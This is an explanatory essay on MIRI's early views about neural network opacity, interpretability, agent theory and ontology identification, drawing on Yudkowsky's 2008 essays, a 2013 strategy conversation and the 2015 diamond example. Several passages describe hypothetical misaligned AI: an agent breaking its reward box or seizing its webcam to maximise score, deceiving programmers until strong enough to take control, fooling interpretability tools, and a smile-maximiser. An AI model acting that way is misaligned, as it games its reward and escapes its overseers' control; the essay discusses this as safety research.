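# Early MIRI views on neural network transparency and agent theory

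## MIRI, opaque learned systems and transparent design

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent human extinction from artificial intelligence. For much of the 2010s, its researchers sought a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner thinks and acts, and they wanted advanced AI to be built by methods its builders understood from the start. The AI industry instead built its strongest systems from neural networks, which learn from data and whose inner workings even their makers struggle to explain. From 2021, MIRI's leading figures praised researchers who try to read the insides of such networks. Whether this was a reversal or an old view applied to a changed field depends on what MIRI's researchers had said about transparency before, and their texts used the word in more than one sense.

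### MIRI and its authors

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that giving such a machine human values was a problem in itself, and the institute turned to it. In 2013 it took its present name and, according to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, shifted its focus to highly theoretical technical research. It added engineering-heavy projects in 2017, and since 2023 it has worked largely on informing the public and policymakers.

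Four people matter most for MIRI's views on transparency. Yudkowsky set out the early ideas in essays on the blog LessWrong and elsewhere. Luke Muehlhauser, executive director until 2015, wrote a survey of AI transparency in 2013. Nate Soares, who succeeded him in June 2015, wrote or co-wrote many of MIRI's strategy statements. Evan Hubinger joined in 2019 and announced in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that he would keep collaborating with researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and other institutions.

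MIRI's research team had only three members in July 2015, according to Soares's post *MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015). Even so, the institute's texts do not always show who believed what. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) carries Soares's byline, but according to a note in it, several staff members wrote the text and the byline mainly signals his endorsement. A sentence on MIRI's website is therefore weak evidence of any one colleague's opinion.

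### Alignment and agent theory

MIRI's best-known statement of its programme is the technical report *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They say it is not enough for a system to seem aligned, and that developers must also have a formal understanding of why their confidence in its alignment is justified.

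Agent theory was supposed to supply part of that understanding. It is the mathematical study of how an ideal or bounded agent should reason, decide and model a world that contains it. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Soares and Fallenstein list four topics under this heading:

- realistic world-models, or how an agent can learn about a physical world while being a part of it;
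- decision theory, or what it means to choose the best available action;
- logical uncertainty, or how to reason about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not had time to deduce;
- Vingean reflection, or how an agent can reason reliably about agents more intelligent than itself, such as its own improved successors.

The same criticism of older theory underlies these topics. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that traditional models place the agent outside its environment, let it model that environment in every detail, and never require it to reason about its own parts. A program running on physical hardware satisfies none of these assumptions.

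Soares and Fallenstein use the history of chess to explain why this work should make AI safer. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player in terms of a tree of possible moves and a procedure for searching it. Nobody can build the full tree, so practical programs use shortcuts, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to say what the shortcuts approximate or why anyone should trust them. MIRI wanted a similar account of general intelligence before anyone built a generally intelligent machine. In 2018 it described the aim more modestly as "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a topic without talking nonsense. Solving the problems in agent theory would let engineers see the problem of building an aligned system clearly,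 though it would not directly tell them how to build one.

### Why a trained network is opaque

A programmer chooses the steps of an ordinary program, and a colleague can ask why a given line is there. The makers of a neural network choose only an arrangement of simple arithmetic units. A training procedure then sets the weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the next. The usual procedure, gradient descent, runs examples through the network, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah, one of the first researchers to study the insides of networks systematically, described the odd result that people cannot directly write a program that classifies images but can set up a network that becomes one.

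A network with four weights is enough to show the difficulty. It takes one number, x, and sends it to two units. The upper unit multiplies x by 2 and the lower unit multiplies it by −0.5. Each passes on its result if that is positive, and passes on zero otherwise. The output adds half of the upper unit's result to twice the lower unit's:

output = 0.5 × max(0, 2x) + 2 × max(0, −0.5x)

Every weight is visible, but no single weight shows what the network computes. To find out, someone has to work through the cases. When x is positive, only the upper unit is active, and the output is 0.5 × 2x = x. When x is negative, only the lower unit is active, and the output is 2 × (−0.5x) = −x. So the network returns the absolute value of x. The weights 4, −1, 0.25 and 1, in the same places, would compute the same function, so the particular values have little significance on their own.

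No one has to choose the weights by hand, because gradient descent can find them. Suppose the upper unit begins with the weights 1 and 0.5. An input of 3 then gives 1.5, but the right answer is 3. One step of gradient descent (on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.05) moves the weights to about 1.11 and 0.73 and the output to about 2.42. Further steps bring the output closer to 3. The final weights depend on the starting weights.

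Changing the last weight in the formula from 2 to −2 makes the network return x for every input x. The new network matches the original on positive inputs, so a tester who tried only those could never tell the two apart, while a person who had worked out the role of the lower unit would see the difference at once. But if x is the gap between two thermometer readings, the original network measures how far the thermometers disagree, and even that person could not learn this from the weights.

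Analyzing the four-weight network takes a few minutes. Large modern networks have billions of weights, and their units rarely have such distinct functions. In MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), Muehlhauser quoted an engineer's remark that inspecting a network's weights "yields little explicit information" about why it produced a given result. A system can be opaque in this sense even if its owners know every weight, because they may still lack a short, true description of what it computes, such as "absolute value" for the small network.

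Soares and Fallenstein used a hardware example to show why testing is not enough. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported using a genetic algorithm, a search that varies and recombines candidate designs, to produce an oscillator. The winning circuit used tracks on the board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would have passed a test in that room but failed with no computers nearby. When this kind of hidden difference concerns a goal, researchers call the problem inner alignment, which means ensuring that a trained system pursues the goal its makers trained it on.

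### Three meanings of transparency

The simplest remedy for opaque learned systems is to build a different kind of system. MIRI's old research page, *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, states a preference for approaches that "can be made transparent". It gives precisely specified decision algorithms as an example and rules out genetic algorithms. In this approach, called transparency by design, developers choose methods that let people follow the system's reasoning from the start. The preference was strong enough that by 2018 MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent.

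Interpretability instead starts with an existing network and tries to explain what it computes. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the internal parts and steps that produce the behaviour. For the small network, this means finding that one unit handles positive inputs and the other negative ones, rather than just observing that the output is never negative. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that this was impossible for real networks. Ignoring the possibility was common among authors in the 2000s and early 2010s.

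In a third meaning, the AI system itself looks inside its world model. A system that plans needs such a model, an internal representation of its surroundings, to predict the results of its actions. Soares observed in 2015 that the known brute-force methods of learning treat each candidate model as a black box. The system can use the model to predict what its sensors will show, but it cannot examine the objects the model represents. This is a serious defect if the system's goal concerns those objects. For example, a system meant to keep a river clean, rather than keep the reading on a pollution gauge low, has to identify the river in its model.

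A system can have either of these properties without the other. A machine might locate the river in a format that no human could read, and people might fully explain a network that had no means of examining itself. So when a MIRI text calls for "inspectable" models, it matters who is to do the inspecting. A demand that machines be able to search their own world models is weak evidence of whether its author expected humans to succeed in reading trained networks.

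### Reading in place of theory, or alongside it

If people learned to read trained networks, agent theory might become unnecessary, because developers could look inside a system, find out what it was trying to do, and discard it if they disliked its goals.

The 2014 agenda suggests an objection to relying on reading a network's weights. Soares and Fallenstein divide formal understanding into two parts: knowing precisely what problem a system is meant to solve, and knowing why this practical system should be expected to solve it. Reading the weights can help explain why the system works, but it does not settle what the system ought to do. For example, discovering that a network computes absolute values does not show whether anyone needed them. The chess analogy supports the same objection, since a person without the idea of a game tree could watch every variable in a chess program and not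 recognise a search. The objection has limits, though, because developers may be able to recognise a plainly bad goal, such as a plan to deceive them, well before they can define a good one.

Reading networks might instead serve as a check alongside theory. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger (2019) reports Olah's hope that developers could audit a system before releasing it, and try again if it had learned the wrong thing. Olah adds the condition that the system must not be actively deceiving the tools. Such an audit can catch errors but doesn't prove that none remain, and it doesn't answer the theorists' questions.

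The remaining possibility is that reading trained networks supplies the observations from which people build a theory. MIRI's 2018 update praises a precedent in physics, where Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with laboratory notes on electromagnetism and James Clerk Maxwell later turned them into a few equations. Trained networks could similarly provide evidence of how systems that work in practice represent the world. However, the 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* rates conceptual advances as more pressing than interpretability and doubts that interpretability will help much with them. The 2014 agenda leaves some room for such evidence, because it says that the question of why a practical system works must wait until practical systems exist.

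### Five claims, and what would count as a change

Praise for interpretability could express any of several beliefs, and an author can hold some of them without the others:

1. The danger claim: powerful opaque systems are dangerous.
2. The readability claim: people can make trained networks readable.
3. The effort claim: trying to read them is worth the effort.
4. The sufficiency claim: reading them is enough for safety, without a theory of agents.
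5. The design claim: safety needs systems that are transparent by design.

The sufficiency claim depends on the readability claim, because reading a network can be enough only if people can read it. It also contradicts the design claim, because if reading an ordinary trained network were enough, nobody would need to build another kind of system. Otherwise the five claims are fairly independent. Someone can accept the effort claim without much confidence in the readability claim. They may support work that is unlikely to succeed because success would be very valuable or because the other options look worse.

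Suppose an author held the danger and design claims in 2014, still held both in 2022, and came to praise interpretability in between. That author would have added the effort claim without withdrawing the other two. Their doctrine would be the same, even if their priorities had changed. This would be true even if they came to praise interpretability because the industry had committed to neural networks and left little else to work on. Valuing interpretability as a check, or as a source of observations for theory, is also compatible with the two earlier claims.

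Dropping the design claim would be a real change, and so would moving from the view that trained networks are unreadable in principle to the view that people can read them. Accepting the sufficiency claim would be the largest change, because it would remove the main argument for agent theory as a safety programme. An intermediate position is that people could make ordinary trained networks safe by reading them with the help of a good theory. Moving to that position from the design claim would mean giving up a good deal while still believing that theory is necessary.

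The absence of interpretability from a MIRI agenda is poor evidence that its authors thought it hopeless or worthless. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that few others were studying. They called program verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification, "absolutely crucial", but left it out because an active community was already working on it. A new colleague's enthusiasm for interpretability is also poor evidence that existing researchers had become more favorable to it. If Hubinger already believed in interpretability when he arrived in 2019, the range of opinion at MIRI widened, but Yudkowsky and Soares need not have changed their minds.

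## Yudkowsky's 2008 essays and MIRI's 2013 survey of transparency

Critics who say that Yudkowsky misjudged neural networks usually point to essays he wrote in late 2008. These essays make two claims that are easy to confuse: a forecast that neural networks were overrated as a route to AI, and a warning that getting an AI to work without understanding it is bad for safety.

### The forecast and the warning

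In "Logical or Connectionist AI?", from November 2008, Yudkowsky criticized dividing AI research into two camps. Logical AI stored knowledge as statements, such as "Socrates is human", and derived new statements from them. Connectionist AI used neural networks. Enthusiasts for networks argued that decades of disappointment with logical AI proved them right. Yudkowsky answered that the failure of one method is no evidence for another when there are many more than two to choose from. He noted that networks had also failed to produce real AI for 30 years, but he drew no conclusion from that. When LessWrong readers reread the old essays, MinibearRex (2012) posted a summary that describes logical and connectionist AI as just two designs out of many.

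The essay is more favorable to neural networks than its reputation suggests. Yudkowsky thought that a trained network involved deeper mathematics than the Socrates example and was the more analyzable of the two. A logical program that contains the word "Human" gets most of its apparent meaning from the person who typed the word, whereas more of a network's computation happens on a chip, where a researcher can inspect it. He also described a robot that learned to run in about a minute, using a biologically inspired network of about twenty neurons. Each neuron had its own name and equation, and the builders knew how the network worked. Evidently he did not regard neural networks as inherently opaque. But this network was small and designed by hand, so the example does not show that he expected anyone to read a large trained one.

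The warning is clearest in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" (7 December 2008). Yudkowsky recounts a conversation with a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky replied that ignorance is a fact about the ignorant person, so it cannot be what makes the network succeed. If you don't know how your AI works, he added, "that is not good. It is bad." He argued that even if someone could build an AI this way, they would have no grounds for predicting that it would do anything good.

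He then listed five ways in which people hoped to get AI without understanding intelligence:

- running the best neural network algorithms on a computer as fast as the brain;
- waiting for the internet to become intelligent;
- giving a machine a huge stock of common-sense facts;
- duplicating a scanned human brain;
- repeating evolution on an enormous computer.

He granted that brain duplication and simulated evolution would work eventually. About the other three he said only that believing in them was not necessarily a mistake, and that all five let people avoid the real problem. So, strictly speaking, he never predicted that large neural networks would fail. But anyone who took the essay as advice would have avoided them, and the industry later built its strongest systems by a route much like the first on his list. In December 2012, a reader commenting on MinibearRex's rerun of the essay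 had already objected that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that people don't understand and that outperform the alternatives. The objection weakens the forecast but not the warning, which concerns what happens when such methods succeed.

Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson in the same weeks touches on whether people could read such a system once they had it. *Shared AI Wins* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2008) discusses Yudkowsky's view that two AIs which each learned about apples from experience would have thoughts "effectively written in a different language". Yudkowsky was explaining why AI projects could not simply trade what their systems had learned, but a human reader would presumably face the same barrier. In reply to "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", Hanson added that some systems are just a mass of details and can be mastered only by mastering those details.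 If a trained network is like that, it has no short description of the "absolute value" kind for a reader to find. Yudkowsky answered only that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will reach them in reasonable time.

### The tank classifier

Yudkowsky (2008) had already made the warning concrete in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The chapter's draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) opens with the claim that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. One of the chapter's examples is a neural network that learned to pick out photographs containing tanks. The researchers adjusted the network until it sorted their training pictures correctly, and it then sorted further pictures correctly without more adjustment.

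*Detecting Tanks*, by jefftk, quotes an early printed version of the story. In it, the researchers took more pictures in the same woods, and the network could no longer tell hidden tanks from plain trees. Eventually someone noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

The researchers in the story followed good practice by holding back pictures for a final test, but those pictures came from the same two days as the rest, so testing on more of them would not have exposed the problem. Yudkowsky thought this kind of failure was especially dangerous because the system appears to work in a fixed context and then fails when the context changes. Someone who could see what the network was responding to would have caught the mistake before the weather changed.

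The tank story is probably a legend. Gwern, a writer who collected versions of it going back to 1992, found that they contradict one another, and traced the likely origin to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Fredkin confirmed this in an email that appears in *Machine Learning and Unintended Consequences*. After a speaker in Los Angeles showed how a "random net" could learn to detect tanks, Fredkin remarked that one picture was obviously from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy one. Gwern found no sign that anyone investigated whether the network had learned to detect the weather instead of tanks, so the story is worthless as evidence of how often such failures happen. Bird and Layzell's oscillator, which relied on radio signals from nearby computers, is a better example because that failure is documented.

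Yudkowsky had used the story to criticise a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, for a superintelligence based on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Hibbard answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network, when it is only a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them. He was right that the framework does not require a neural network, but a machine that uses any learned classifier to recognise its reward will inherit the classifier's mistakes. By 2004 Hibbard was recommending two layers. In the first, people's expressions of agreement train the machine to recognise happiness. In the second, the happiness it recognises rewards its actions. This gives people a chance to correct the classifier if they notice that it has learned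 the wrong thing.

### Muehlhauser's survey

The fullest treatment of transparency that MIRI published in this period is Muehlhauser's post of August 2013. Muehlhauser says the field's consensus is hard to identify, so he summarises "one common view" in order to raise complications, rather than stating a doctrine. He thanks Yudkowsky, among others, for feedback, so Yudkowsky had a chance to object but may not have agreed with all of it.

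The argument begins with black-box testing, in which engineers feed a system inputs and check the outputs. This gives some confidence, but nobody can test every combination of inputs, and in a safety-critical system a single failure that the tests missed may be fatal. Engineers who can also inspect how the system works have other ways to check it. The strongest is formal verification, or mathematical proof, which can expose "corner bugs" that tests tend to miss. By 2013 engineers had applied it to at least parts of flight control systems, pacemakers and compilers. Muehlhauser acknowledges that a proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee the conditions of use, and that in one project that writers often cite as a major application of formal methods, only about a tenth of the system went through them.

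He then compares the transparency of several families of AI methods. In logical systems, programmers usually write the knowledge by hand as statements with exact meanings, so a reader can examine each statement and look for contradictions. Bayesian networks, which represent variables and the probabilistic links between them, are also fairly easy to inspect. Neural networks are much less transparent because their weights are so hard to interpret. Evolutionary algorithms, such as the one that produced Bird and Layzell's oscillator, also do poorly on transparency. They often produce long programs in which the useful part is buried among irrelevant pieces, and working out by hand what that part does is sometimes almost impossible. Muehlhauser says that the most capable methods tend to be the least transparent, and that for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a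 person's, reliability should come before capability.

In his notes, he writes that if engineers could copy a whole human brain into a computer today, the copy would be mostly a black box, even though they could search every bit of it. He expects advances in neuroscience to make it more transparent. On this view, opacity depends partly on what people currently know, so research can reduce it without changing the system.

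Muehlhauser took one of his comparisons from a chapter on machine ethics by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky explained the example behind it that October in a discussion with three visitors, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Bostrom had needed a present-day problem in machine ethics, and Yudkowsky, with some effort, came up with a bank whose loan approval system turns down black applicants. The bank forbids the system to use race, but the system uses something correlated with race instead. According to Yudkowsky, something very like this later happened.

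In this example, a test can reveal that the bank rejects black applicants more often, but it may not reveal which piece of information is serving as a proxy for race. If the system is a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the applicant, an auditor can inspect the branches to look for the proxy. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky warned that if the system is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to understand why, or even how, it reached its judgments.

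### Early ways to read a network

Opaque methods might not stay opaque, however, and MIRI's survey mentions two techniques for interpreting networks. One is rule extraction, in which researchers derive a set of rules about concepts people recognise from a trained network, and then analyse the rules for safety. For the four-weight network described earlier, the extracted rules might be "if x is positive, return x; if x is negative, return −x". Muehlhauser judged the existing methods fairly primitive and not yet widely applicable, but thought further research could improve them.

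The other technique, now known as activation maximisation, appears only in a note. A researcher picks one unit of the network and searches for the input that makes it respond most strongly. Muehlhauser cites a 2011 text by the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, who used the technique on a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input while keeping most of its units inactive. Ng's network was trained on images, and the inputs he found showed the features its units had learned to detect.

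With x limited to values between −1 and 1, activation maximisation on the four-weight network gives 1 for the upper unit and −1 for the lower unit. This correctly suggests that one unit handles positive inputs and the other negative ones. But the altered network, which returns x rather than its absolute value, has the same two units and differs only in how it combines their results, so activation maximisation would give the same answers for both networks. To understand a network, a reader needs to know both what each part responds to and what the network does with the responses.

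Muehlhauser concluded that people who want future AI to be safe can "invest disproportionately in transparent AI methods, and also in techniques" for making opaque methods clearer. He called this an opportunity for differential technological development, which means advancing safer technologies faster than dangerous ones. So in 2013 MIRI's executive director was already presenting work on reading neural networks as worthwhile. But the recommendation took up only half a sentence, Muehlhauser offered it as a consequence of the common view, and he proposed no project for MIRI.

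He also attached three caveats, each of which makes it harder to say that safety requires one family of methods. A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to understand than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but it is much less clear that 100,000 rules are easier to understand than 100,000 nodes. A user can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of some fact, which the logical system may not allow. But he thought a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept might be no clearer than a large neural network.

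The categories also may not predict transparency very well, since a programmer can in principle express the same probabilistic model in logic or as a Bayesian network. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, one of the October visitors, raised a related objection to Yudkowsky's claim that a person can simply read a single decision tree. He replied that a branch may depend on an arbitrary mathematical combination of the inputs, and that reading the branch doesn't help someone who cannot interpret the combination.

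Muehlhauser's last caveat, about user interfaces, asks how much a system's transparency depends on the system itself and how much on the tools people use to inspect it. To show how much interfaces can matter, he mentions Iran Air Flight 655, which US forces shot down partly because the display of a ship's missile system was unclear. If good tools can make a large difference, neural networks may have seemed opaque in 2013 as much because of the tools available as because of the networks themselves, and the argument for building a different kind of system is weaker.

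### The strategy conversation of October 2013

The October visitors were Steinhardt, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, who later became head of Anthropic and in 2025 published an essay urging more work on interpretability. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he kept hearing Steinhardt and Amodei criticise MIRI's strategy.

Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching an AGI project 30 years later and handing over results that would make its system safe. He thought the developers needed to have worked with safety in mind "from the ground up". He allowed that some technique might get a safe AI out of a powerful system "built of arbitrary stuff", but he did not know what it would be and was not counting on it. Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software, where engineers choose a different architecture because they need guarantees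 about behaviour. He said the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", a kluge being a clumsy assembly of parts that happens to work. He thought a team that cared about safety from the start would build something very different.

Steinhardt was not convinced that safety had to come in at the beginning. He thought that the more technical safety work people do, the later they can add its results to a system. Amodei said that nobody understood exactly what the best visual systems were doing internally, but he doubted that an AI containing such a module would necessarily be dangerous. He thought the AI might well come to understand the module and its limitations for itself.

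Yudkowsky's answer was milder than the phrase "from the ground up" suggests. He was "basically happy" to put a vision module in a safe AI if it learned its parameters by a well-understood procedure and supplied information without making decisions. He was much more nervous about learned components that choose actions, especially those that decide how the system modifies itself. His design claim was about the overall architecture. A safe design could have opaque parts where their freedom did no harm, but he doubted that anyone could fit a safe architecture on top of a large, improvised system. He also limited his reassurance to the algorithms of the day at their existing scale, and said he would be far more worried about them on a computer the size of the Moon.

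To explain the worry, Yudkowsky described an AI whose real goal is to produce smiles. At first it can do this only by making people happy, so it passes 10,000 tests. Once it is powerful enough to make smiling faces directly, it covers the world with them. Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI strangely brittle, since it apparently could not tell happiness from a smile. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI. Failed predictions correct an AI's false beliefs, but nothing in the world corrects a goal its makers did not intend. The less transparent the internals, he said, the greater the chance of an unforeseen failure.

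Amodei thought that people could catch such problems by having the AI print out its internal state, including the expected results of its plans. Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI for a way to cure malaria and getting an answer that contains a second, smaller AI. The readout labels it a "malaria curing efficiency modulator", and the humans do not realise what it is. He also feared that every explanation would have to pass through the AI's goal-directed reasoning. Its answer to a question about one of its goals might run to five pages of English, because it would first have to explain its concepts. These doubts concern explanations that the AI produces, which researchers do not depend on when they analyse a network's weights directly, although they may still have trouble with its concepts.

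Even so, he regarded the difficulty of transparency as an open question. He said that if safe AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, "it will be because it's easier to do transparency than I think". Amodei called this the linchpin of their disagreement. Karnofsky split it into two questions, how hard transparency would be and how much developers would care about it without special encouragement.

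Yudkowsky was pessimistic about developers' interest in transparency. He argued that researchers first find an algorithm that works and only then try to interpret it, and that if this proves hard, they give up and use the algorithm anyway. Steinhardt thought the two activities were more mixed, because people have to understand a system to some extent to debug it. Yudkowsky's knowledge of the field was shaky at this point. He suggested that neural networks had "lost", and Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yet Yudkowsky also praised newer networks whose users looked at the intermediate units to see what categories the system was forming.

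Amodei then asked whether a good outcome would require the field to give transparency twice, ten times or a hundred times as much attention. Yudkowsky rejected the premise, saying that more effort on transparency would not by itself produce a safe AI unless the nature of AI happened to make transparency easy. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, he later asked Karnofsky how a machine could still go wrong if it worked exactly as Karnofsky wanted and was as transparent as he liked. Karnofsky answered that the wrong person might get hold of it. When Yudkowsky pressed for other ways, Steinhardt objected that Yudkowsky was getting far ahead of himself, because there were much simpler problems to solve first.

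Karnofsky agreed that people would have to solve the philosophical problems of safe AI, but thought they would do it better in a future laboratory, where they could experiment with a working AI, than by pure theory in 2013. Yudkowsky compared putting humans in the loop before solving the basic problem to building a theorem-prover without knowing how an ideal one would work with unlimited computing power. He wanted to know exactly what problem he was solving before he relied on people to supervise the solution.

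## The 2015 diamond example and the demand for inspectable world models

Two years after the strategy conversation, Soares turned Yudkowsky's demand for an exact statement of the problem into a way of choosing what to research. In *MIRI's Approach* he asks what people would still be unable to do if the challenge were far simpler, for instance with a computer the size of Jupiter and a very straightforward goal. His main example is a machine that makes as much diamond as possible. Soares and Fallenstein had stated the problem more technically the year before, in a few dense paragraphs of *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), the original version of the agenda they later retitled *Agent Foundations*.

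### The circuit that became a radio

Soares begins by claiming that much of the risk from machine superintelligence comes from people building systems they do not fully understand, and that researchers were already doing this with deep neural networks. To show what can go wrong, he uses the evolved oscillator described earlier. The experimenters' account differs from his in ways that affect how well the example supports his claim.

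Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a board of programmable switches that could connect ten transistors in any pattern. A computer tested candidate circuits on the real board and bred new candidates from those that scored best. The target was a steady signal at 25 kHz. An oscillator normally gets its timing from a capacitor, but the experimenters deliberately left capacitors out. Soares writes, not quite accurately, that the algorithm avoided the built-in capacitors. Transistors were so unlikely to oscillate by chance that the scoring also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise.

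Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. But the makeshift radios scored well without oscillating stably, because the signals they amplified were steady enough over the two milliseconds of each test.

Soares infers that a powerful search can reach its goal in a way nobody anticipated. If the experimenters had first tried their algorithm on a simulated board, they would have included every feature they considered relevant. They would not have thought to include radio reception, so the simulation would not have shown what the algorithm would do with real hardware. He concludes that extensive testing is essential but not sufficient, and that people also need to understand how the search works and why it should produce only satisfactory solutions.

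The circuits that did oscillate are stronger evidence for this conclusion than the radio, which a fairly ordinary test exposed. Bird and Layzell examined the circuits with an oscilloscope and saw that the radio's signal was unsteady. Some of the oscillating circuits stopped working when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Simulations of the circuits did not oscillate, even when they included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected in the real ones. Bird and Layzell had the physical circuits, although they could not probe inside the switches, and they still found it difficult to say exactly how the circuits worked.

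Bird and Layzell also point out that constraining the evolutionary process would make the circuits easier to understand but would give up any advantages of unconventional design. MIRI was willing to accept that loss for the sake of safety, but a developer who mainly wants the most capable system has a reason not to.

### A predictor with unlimited computing power

Some AI problems are hard only because computers are too slow. Soares gives computer vision as an example. He describes an indestructible box that shows a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers. People already know how to write a program that, with unlimited computing power, would become very good at answering. Soares regards deep learning as a powerful tool for such problems, which people can solve in principle but not by brute force in practice. He wanted MIRI to work on problems that nobody could solve even with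 a Jupiter-sized computer.

The brute-force program treats every possible computer program, up to some limit of size, as a hypothesis about the box. It discards every hypothesis that conflicts with what it has observed. If a sensor has shown light, light, dark, then only programs that output light, light, dark survive. The survivors do not count equally, because simpler hypotheses are more likely to be right. In the standard version, each surviving program p gets the weight

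weight(p) = 2^(−length of p in bits)

Soares and Fallenstein trace the predictor to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work. In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended it into AIXI, an agent that also acts and receives rewards.

Suppose that only two programs survive, one of 10 bits and one of 12 bits. The 10-bit program has weight 2^(−10), or 1/1024, and the 12-bit program has weight 2^(−12), or 1/4096. The ratio is 4 to 1, so the agent gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Real hypotheses would be far longer, but only the difference in length affects the ratio.

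The agent now has to choose between two actions, A and B. It runs both programs on each action and reads off the rewards they predict:

| Action | Reward predicted by the 10-bit program | Reward predicted by the 12-bit program | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5 |

The agent chooses A, even though the more probable program slightly favours B. It uses only the programs' outputs and doesn't need to know how either program produced them, which is what Soares means when he calls the hypotheses opaque.

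It is also why the box has to be indestructible. An agent that cares only about the score and finds a way to break the box open will very probably alter it to always give the highest score.

### Why the predictor cannot count diamonds

Now suppose the goal is diamond, which Soares defines as carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The agent would need to calculate something like this for each action:

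expected diamond = 0.8 × D(state of the 10-bit program) + 0.2 × D(state of the 12-bit program)

Here D is a rule that takes a program's internal state and returns the amount of diamond in the world that the state represents. Nobody knows how to write D. The agent could find the predicted reward because every hypothesis had to output one in an agreed place, but there is no agreed place for diamonds. If a program represents diamonds at all, it does so somewhere in its internal state, in its own format.

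Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website where Yudkowsky and others explained alignment problems, describes a format in which D would be easy. Each carbon atom appears as the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bound to, so D only has to count the 6s whose list contains exactly four other 6s. If the 10-bit program uses this format and its state contains three such atoms, the first term of the sum is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. But if the 12-bit program stores field strengths at points on a grid, a 6 in its memory need not represent a carbon atom, and counting 6s gives a meaningless number. The sum is then undefined, even though both programs may predict the agent's camera input equally well. Similarly, quite different weights in the four-weight network computed the same function.

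In a much stranger example from Arbital, the program predicts the agent's sensor readings by simulating a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and takes up the task of predicting them. To count diamonds in the agent's own surroundings, D would have to find the civilisation within the program, decode its thoughts, and locate whichever of its concepts resembles diamond.

If the agent were instead rewarded for pictures of diamonds, it could do just as well by seizing control of its own webcam and showing it pictures. Soares and Fallenstein expect this of any agent that is extremely good at maximising a function of its observations. They argue that punishing the agent for trying would only give it a reason to deceive its programmers until it was strong enough to take control. Soares adds that programmers could identify a reward button in the agent's world model by hand, which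 is much easier than identifying carbon atoms. However, he doubts that a signal controlled by a much less intelligent supervisor can always define correct behaviour.

He concludes that a system meant to affect the world reliably needs world models that are "amenable to inspection". Soares and Fallenstein call the underlying difficulty ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of basic things a model is made of. In January, MIRI (2015) had released Soares's separate technical report *Formalizing two problems of realistic world models*, which covers the problem in more detail.

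### From atoms to quantum fields

Programs can use any format, but the builders could require a single one. Arbital describes an agent that considers only universes made of classical atoms, all written in the format with the 6s. This agent can count the diamonds in every hypothesis it has. But real atoms consist of smaller particles that follow quantum mechanics, so when the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, it has no hypothesis that describes them directly. Its simplest remaining explanation is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's webcam shows. The agent will then try to make diamond in the imaginary universe outside the simulation, and it is far from obvious what it would do in the real one.

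Allowing hypotheses about quantum fields does not solve the problem by itself. The agent's goal is defined by counting 6s, and a model made of fields has none. A person would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and keep wanting diamonds. According to Arbital, nobody had even a candidate formula for making this adjustment. Physics also cannot settle every part of it, such as whether someone who values diamond should count carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons.

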